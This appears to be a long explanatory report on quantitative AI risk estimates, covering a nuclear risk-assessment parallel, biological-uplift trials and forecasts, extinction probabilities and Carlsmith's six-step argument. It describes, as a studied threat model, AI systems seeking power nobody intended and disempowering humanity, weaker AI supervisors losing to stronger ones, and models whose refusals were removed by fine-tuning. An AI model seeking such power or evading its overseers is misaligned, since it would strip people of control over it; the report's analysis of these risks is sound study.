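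The full study ran to thousands of pages, and most people read only the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with everyday risks. It put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 in a car accident, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. It also estimated that an accident killing a thousand people at any of the 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. For the worst accident it considered, the study estimated about 3,300 early deaths and some 45,000 later deaths from cancer.

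Opponents of nuclear power attacked the study, and doubts in Congress led the regulator to appoint a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group, which reported in September 1978, praised the method and wanted the regulator to use it more widely. But it found the calculations very hard to follow and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of five in either direction. It also said that the executive summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

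In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a minor fault and got worse because a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in the largest pipes. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident fitted that finding, although neither plant in the study was the same make as the Three Mile Island reactor.

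The method's standing then recovered. In 1986 the regulator adopted numerical safety goals, in 1988 it asked every operator to look for weak points in its plants, and in 1995 it committed to using probabilistic risk assessment throughout its work. A common benchmark today is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. SaferAI's researchers argue that the method recovered because producing even imperfect numbers forced people to write down assumptions, which others could then criticize and improve.

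### How far the parallel holds

SaferAI says its models are better for setting priorities than for predicting losses. The history of WASH-1400 supports this part of its case well, because the study's ranking of causes was useful before anyone had fixed its unreliable totals. But SaferAI's ranking has weaker support, because in eight of the nine scenarios it comes from a language model's estimates.

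SaferAI has also avoided the 1975 nuclear study's most damaging mistake. Its executive summary doesn't compare the risk with everyday hazards, whether to reassure or to alarm, and it warns against using the exact figures. The danger is that others will make such comparisons when they quote the models. Jan and Charbel's sentence about 10,000 deaths is the same kind of statement as the nuclear study's comparison with meteorites, but it is alarming instead of reassuring.

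Other parts of the parallel are weaker. Engineers can record how often pumps and valves fail, and unlike attackers, pumps and valves don't change their behaviour when someone strengthens the defences. Roger made the related point that modelling contributes much more in the nuclear case, because it combines many known parts into a total that nobody could guess. In SaferAI's models, the experts have to guess nearly every part.

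Nuclear safety has never relied on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain events. A reactor must have a containment building whatever its calculated risk. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, since nobody can fully explain how their systems work. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI whose safety can be proved.

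Cybercrime models should be easier to test than reactor models in one respect, because attacks are far more frequent than core melts. Large American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one core melt. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one by now would be about 22%, so half a century of experience neither confirms nor refutes his figure. Ransomware gangs carry out thousands of attacks a year, so a forecast that losses will double could be proved wrong within twelve months. But victims often keep quiet, failed attacks leave few records, and investigators seldom know whether the attacker used AI. SaferAI's researchers say they haven't yet tested their models against real incidents and want help from people with the data.

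Analysts of AI-enabled cyberattack will also have much less time to correct their models than the nuclear engineers did. Surry and Peach Bottom are still running, and analysts have had fifty years to correct their models of plants like these. SaferAI's estimates stop at an AI that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, so any stronger system gets the same risk estimate.

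## Estimates of biological risk in the argument over open models and safeguards

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers, and the company can't take it back. If the company keeps the weights private, people have to use the model through the company's servers, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and tighten its filters later. Since 2023, both sides of the argument over publishing weights have relied on estimates of how much AI would help someone carry out a biological attack. These estimates come from experiments with volunteers, surveys of forecasters, and risk models like the ones SaferAI built for cyberattacks.

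### A hackathon without a control group

In 2023 a group around Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing pandemics, ran a short exercise with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The group asked participants to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus by typing openly malicious questions into two versions of the model, the ordinary one and one that had lost its refusals through extra training. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire such viruses.

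Comparing the two versions shows the effect of removing the refusals, but not whether the model helped more than a search engine would have, because no participants worked with the internet alone.

The exercise caused alarm anyway. The news site The Decoder reported one geneticist's view that the radical solution was not to publish weights. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the risks were overstated and that regulating open models would hand control of AI to a few corporations. Meta had released Llama 2, so he was defending his employer's policy.

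The most detailed criticism came from *Propaganda or Science*, in which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about open release and found no good evidence in any of them. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders couldn't see, and the rest ultimately relied on a single experiment without a control group. One of the hackathon's researchers accepted the same criticism of their own paper, agreeing that without a group using only Google, the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 raised the risk from non-experts. They maintained that their main point was about future models.

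Much of the debate in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* was about this distinction. Defenders of the policy paper pointed to a footnote saying it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn answered that the paper made recommendations for the present, but its factual claims were about models indefinitely far in the future. A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity group that Esvelt co-founded, added that people in the field had evidence they considered too dangerous to publish. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants a law passed on the basis of secret information should make the rest of their reasoning unusually easy to test and pay critics to examine it.

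### Two controlled studies and an argument about significance

Two controlled studies followed in January 2024. RAND, an American research institute, asked twelve teams of three to plan a biological attack on paper, with up to seven weeks and 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Judges scored the plans out of nine. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. With about four teams in each condition, only a very large effect would have been significant.

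OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 higher. OpenAI said the gains were not statistically significant and described the uplift as mild at most.

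Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI said that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested only that. OpenAI had compared many outcomes, so it had set a stricter standard for each one. This is normal practice, because ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 40% chance of producing at least one. But the stricter standard protects against seeing an effect that isn't there, and a company deciding whether to add safeguards has more to lose from missing a real one. The study could not show that GPT-4 was safe or that a gain of 0.88 points mattered. OpenAI itself said that it was difficult to turn such results into a threshold for risk.

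The two studies also tested different kinds of models. RAND's teams used public chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI's unrestricted version was closer to what an attacker could make from an open-weight model.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the end of that year and found that existing studies were speculative or methodologically immature, and that current models did not pose an immediate risk. Some of its authors work at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, though others are at universities. The paper's conclusion was a fair reading of the evidence, but small studies that found little evidence of risk were also weak grounds for reassurance.

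### What the forecasters said

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, or that governments and companies had taken certain precautions.

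| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament run by the institute generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risks than experts did, except for natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts.

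The second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all non-experts can make a flu virus is surely more dangerous than one in which AI passes a written test, yet its median risk estimate was slightly lower. Medians from a small group are noisy, so the gap may mean nothing. Still, the experts apparently didn't distinguish much between very different degrees of danger.

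The last row appealed to supporters of safeguards because it suggests that precautions could cancel most of the added risk. It is weaker evidence about open release because it combines three precautions: closed weights, protection against users who try to trick a model into answering, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The estimate would be 0.4% even if screening DNA orders accounted for most of the reduction and closing the weights added little.

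Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030. SecureBio, which worked with the institute, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed by April 2025. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) combined the two results and reported that human-caused pandemics could now be "five times more likely" than a year earlier. That conclusion doesn't follow from a conditional forecast, because someone who expects AI to pass after 2030 probably assumes it will also have advanced a great deal in other ways by then. If AI passes early, the forecaster might conclude that the world is more dangerous, or that the test was easier than it looked.

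### From uplift to expected deaths

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers on that survey, also made the most complete attempt to estimate how many deaths uplift would cause. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. It divides people with enough money into three groups: biologists with laboratory PhDs, science graduates, and everyone else. For each group, it estimates its size, how many could do the laboratory work, how many of those would get past suppliers and the police, and how many would try in a given year. Two more parameters are the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

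In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, and also helps with planning. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Multiplying his central estimates gives nearly the same probabilities and shows where the increase comes from.

| Changes, added one at a time | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
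|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates able to do the work: 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists able to do the work: 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others able to do the work: 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Righetti defined his scenario by the first change, which a trial could measure and which accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the last change, the assumption that people will be more willing to try if they know AI can help them. Doubling the willingness of graduates and others would add only 0.04 percentage points in the baseline, but it adds 0.45 once AI has made many more people capable. Righetti finds the same pattern with larger changes among graduates. Raising either laboratory success or willingness alone keeps deaths below 33,000 a year, but raising both can push them above 100,000. He names willingness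 as one of the parameters with the weakest evidence.

The 14,000 is also lower than his inputs imply, since a 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to about 26,000 deaths a year. The 14,000 is the median of his simulations, which range from 1,200 to 305,000, and the average is higher. Campaigners for safeguards could defend a larger number, while opponents could cite his reviewers.

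Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to read a draft and make their own estimates, and he described their results as similar. With AI, the group's median estimate of expected deaths a year rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the experts alone it rose from 5,000 to 7,000, so they attributed about 2,000 deaths a year to AI, while he attributed 12,000. He acknowledges that seeing his figures first may have pulled the reviewers' estimates towards his. He published an executable model as a web calculator.

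*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, gives a much larger estimate, that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Its explanation mentions a pandemic that kills 30 million people, like COVID-19, and an increase in yearly risk of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying those numbers gives a little over 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest must come from even deadlier pandemics or a larger increase in risk. The essay says the estimate depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

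Unusually for a document with such an estimate of bioterrorism risk, the essay advises people who worry most about losing control of advanced AI not to campaign against open release at this level of ability. It argues that open weights help outside researchers study AI safety, which could reduce the larger danger of an AI takeover. It puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, an estimate at least as uncertain as the one for bioterrorism.

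Campaigners who want to say how many people a model would kill also have to choose an average death toll per epidemic. If the rise in the experts' estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% were all due to one model, the 10,000 expected deaths in Jan and Charbel's example would require an average of about 830,000 deaths per epidemic. The survey's minimum of 100,000 would give 1,200 expected deaths, and Righetti's 2.5 million would give 30,000.

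### Compared with what?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published evidence about biological risk in 2025 that supported opposite decisions. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, saying it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which volunteers had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25% for those with only the internet, 42% for those with Anthropic's less capable Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic reported a 2.5-fold uplift from Opus 4.

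In August OpenAI published the weights of a model family called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattack, because outsiders could do the same. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk, and with open-weight models from other developers. The altered model did worse than o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of the best open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

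This is an argument from marginal risk, which counts only the danger a release adds, given what people can already get. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had set out the idea in 2024. It is the right measure for a single release decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download.

Estimates of a model's uplift depend largely on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4's uplift was 2.5 over the internet but 1.5 over Sonnet 4. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with the internet, its result would have included all the help that other open models already provide.

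| Study | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | The same model with its refusals | The effect of removing refusals |
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024; Anthropic, 2025 | The internet alone | All the help AI gives |
| The trial Righetti proposed | The internet and AI from 2023 | Help from progress since 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Existing models, especially open ones | Help added by one release |

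When every developer assesses only marginal risk, small increases can add up without anyone deciding whether the total is acceptable. If each new open model is 10% more helpful to an attacker than the best one before it, each release looks negligible, but after ten releases the help has grown to 2.6 times its original level. Companies could avoid this by also reporting the difference from a fixed baseline, as Righetti's proposed trial would.

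Comparing a model only with the internet has the opposite fault, because it credits a company's safeguards with preventing help that attackers could get elsewhere. When Anthropic restricted Opus 4, o3 was available without comparable safeguards, according to the 2025 essay on open weights. Anthropic might reply that some company has to go first. The restriction also had a downside for Anthropic, since filters block legitimate biologists as well. Some critics see warnings about open models as self-serving when they come from companies that sell access to closed ones, but that motive can't explain why a company would restrict its own product.

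### Novices in the laboratory

All the experiments described so far took place on paper or on a screen, but in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran one in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The experiment randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks like those involved in building a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

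Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who had AI (5.2%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers devised a combined analysis, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

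Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a "positive trend" because the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step. The results at each step aren't independent evidence, though, since anyone who reaches a later step has already passed the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, so the result can't rule out a doubling. But it is fairly strong evidence against the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, because the plausible difference, based on the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's proposed trial would give participants more time but a harder goal. It would also allow the control group to use AI from 2023, which should make a large difference less likely.

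The trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members' products it tested, and from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics. Each funder had one seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome.

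| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the most about the work, were the least accurate, though there were only 17 of them. The figures for laboratory success in risk models usually come from experts like these.

The same participants estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

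These answers also weaken the claim that the risk had risen fivefold. By the time of the first survey, AI had already passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the estimate to 1.5%, yet the new group's median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the groups were different and some companies had added safeguards in the meantime. If a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median would still rise, from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase is smaller than the sevenfold one in Righetti's model, which assumes a laboratory gain only half as large.

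Evidence from computer-based tasks suggests the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. In one long written test, AI made no clear difference. Anthropic reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on planning tasks with its AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant gain, although none of their plans was fully workable.

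The critics of 2023 were right to demand a control group, and the trial does not support the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could enable novices to build viruses. But AI now helps people more than a search engine does on written biology tasks, which the hackathon claimed but did not show. The hackathon's prediction about future models remains open. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and 40% of the participants who had AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

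One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, so a company can't wait for a trial before every release. It could release first and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. The researcher notes that this works only for releases a company can reverse, which rules out open weights.

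## Probabilities of human extinction as arguments for regulation

Bioterrorism risk models estimate deaths from one kind of attack, but some AI researchers estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone. In September 2026, one of these estimates reached Congress. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). Within days, members of both parties were calling for new rules.

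Hubinger offered his estimate as a personal view. Other extinction probabilities come from an argument broken into steps, a survey of researchers or a forecasting tournament. The same figure, such as 10%, is different evidence depending on which method produced it.

### Personal estimates

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) collected several of these estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun calls all such estimates wild guesses but thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems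 despite safety risk*.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20% in August 2026 and called any such estimate a "gut feeling". In 2023 he had said 10% to 50%, as Alexander (2026) recalls in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He may have good reasons for the change, but the estimates alone don't show them.

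These figures also refer to different events and periods. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. At a constant rate, Hubinger's 10% within a decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, so it is a much stronger claim than 10% for the whole century.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to set out the reasoning behind a probability of AI catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was working on existential risk at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy at the time. He considered one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that can plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion. Some of these systems then seek power that nobody meant them to have.

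He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the estimates together. The last two columns of this table show the first five estimates shifted by ten percentage points.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
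| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **12.0%** | **1.8%** |

The 5% estimate is for the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures in which people survive but have no say over what happens. Newspapers are therefore wrong to call it a 5% chance of extinction.

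A difference of ten percentage points is well within Carlsmith's own uncertainty. When he tried low and high values for every step, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

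Many of his critics thought 5% was too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, had already described a "multiple stage fallacy" in estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps. He argued that people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps lowers the product. They also fail to imagine how much the world would have changed if the earlier steps had come true, so they underestimate the probability of later steps.

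In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what must happen for humanity to reach safety. Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, made a similar point. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If safety requires six things and each has a 90% chance, which is not a pessimistic estimate for any one of them, the chance of getting all six is 53%, leaving a 47% chance of failure.

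Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replied that reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide conditions that must hold, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also rebuilt the argument with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he acknowledged that this was a weak check because he had long been thinking in terms of the original six. He accepted that his figure is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all of his premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two to account for this.

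Others can at least use Carlsmith's structure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, he attributed the difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his own greater optimism about remedies. Two people who share a structure and a professional circle tend to reach similar estimates, so their closeness is weak evidence that 5% is right. But anyone can see where they disagree, which is the advantage that SaferAI's researchers claimed for breaking a total into steps.

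### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". More than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least 10%, according to Alexander.

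The apparent doubling in a year may be mostly due to wording. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Together, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

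Scientific American argued that the framing of the extinction question was a problem, and that attention to speculative futures crowds out discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers methodological criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She gave New Scientist a better, more modest defence, that a general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. The surveys support this. Writing papers on machine learning gives nobody special knowledge of how civilisations end, but the answers make it hard to believe that only a fringe takes the danger seriously.

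Newer surveys cover different questions. A chart in Scribner's article shows that experts surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, and a 12.8% chance of such harm from false information. Catastrophe here must mean something far short of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could hold that preference whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

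### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when people who disagree about the risk of human extinction have to argue with one another. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related fields made forecasts alone, then in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The institute published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

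The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

The institute then brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for a longer exchange. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups thought very bad outcomes from AI were fairly likely over a thousand years, so much of their dispute was about how quickly those outcomes might occur.

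Forecasts of the speed of AI progress can be checked against events, and both groups did badly. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' instinct that things usually change slowly, although that instinct serves them well on most questions. It doesn't confirm the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk, because forecasting mathematical progress more accurately doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

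| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | At least 10% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

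Respondents who are more involved in the subject give higher estimates. This may be because people who study the danger learn how serious it is, or because people who already believe in it choose to study it. Carlsmith worried about this kind of selection in his own case, since nearly everyone he discussed the question with was involved because they were concerned.

### A calculation like the one before Trinity

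Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI. In May 2025 he said that any company trying to build superintelligence should calculate the probability of losing control of it and publish the percentage. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled approving the first nuclear test, Trinity, once he knew that the odds of setting fire to the atmosphere were below about three in a million.

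Tegmark and his colleagues had begun with a paper on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They measured how often the supervisor won in simple games, modelled how its chances fell as the gap in ability grew, and found that in most of the games it usually lost to a much stronger opponent. Tegmark hoped that if several companies did such calculations, their agreement would create pressure for common safety rules.

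The precedent is weaker than it sounds. The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether burning nitrogen could release energy faster than the fireball lost it, and found that it couldn't at any temperature they considered. They didn't estimate a probability, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later rejected Compton's three in a million. The calculation was possible because the physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system acquires goals, and a supervisor's record in a game can't supply one. Still, a company that had to publish its calculation would have to reveal its assumptions, which neither Hubinger's employer nor its rivals do when their staff quote a percentage.

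### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, by deriving it from a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither method is available for AI extinction. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, and they see no reason why a government should defer to it.

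The objection also applies to forecasters with excellent records, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated estimates of rare events. Under the usual rule, which squares the error, giving 1% to an event whose true chance is 0.01% adds about a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as giving 60% to heads on a fair coin toss. A forecaster could overstate rare events a hundredfold for a whole career and still rank among the best.

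They also argue on political grounds that a government restricting what people may build owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense whichever forecaster is right, such as strengthening defences against attacks AI might enable.

Carlsmith had already given the standard reply that people who act without a forecast are still betting. A legislature that leaves advanced AI alone acts as if the risk were small or rules wouldn't reduce it. Carlsmith also thought numbers were better than phrases like "significant risk". Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once gave a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon,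 which could mean 2% or 40%.

Estimates of extinction risk can be useful even when they vary widely. If a safety rule removed a tenth of the risk, then with eight billion people alive it would save about 3 million lives in expectation at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and 200 million at 25%. Either figure is enough to justify independent audits.

A rule that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 800 lives in expectation even if that risk were only one in a million. American regulators, who value a life at more than $10 million, would spend at least $8 billion on that. If the rule is justified at both one in a million and 25%, the argument for it depends very little on the probability of extinction and almost entirely on the one-tenth reduction, which is an invented figure. Extinction probabilities are baselines, and a regulator needs to know how much a particular rule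 would change them. Hardly any effort has gone into that question compared with estimating p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures can't settle how strict a rule should be, but the figures are still enough to rebut the claim that the risk is too silly to discuss.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that a probability presupposes a list of things that could happen and nobody can write that list for advanced AI. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The proposal follows American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to price a bomb scattering radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The underwriters would have no more data than anyone else, so their probabilities would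 still be judgements, but their loss estimates would concern a specific event. Carpenter and his colleagues expect that spelling out a scenario would also restrain people who are too pessimistic. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, discloses research support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

### The curve in AI 2027

Carlsmith's first step depends on when powerful AI arrives, and the most widely read forecast of its arrival was *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It is a story in which AI automates AI research within a few years, and humanity dies in one of its two endings. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it.

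The story drew on a timelines model. One version started from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. That length had been doubling at a fairly steady pace, but the modellers gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

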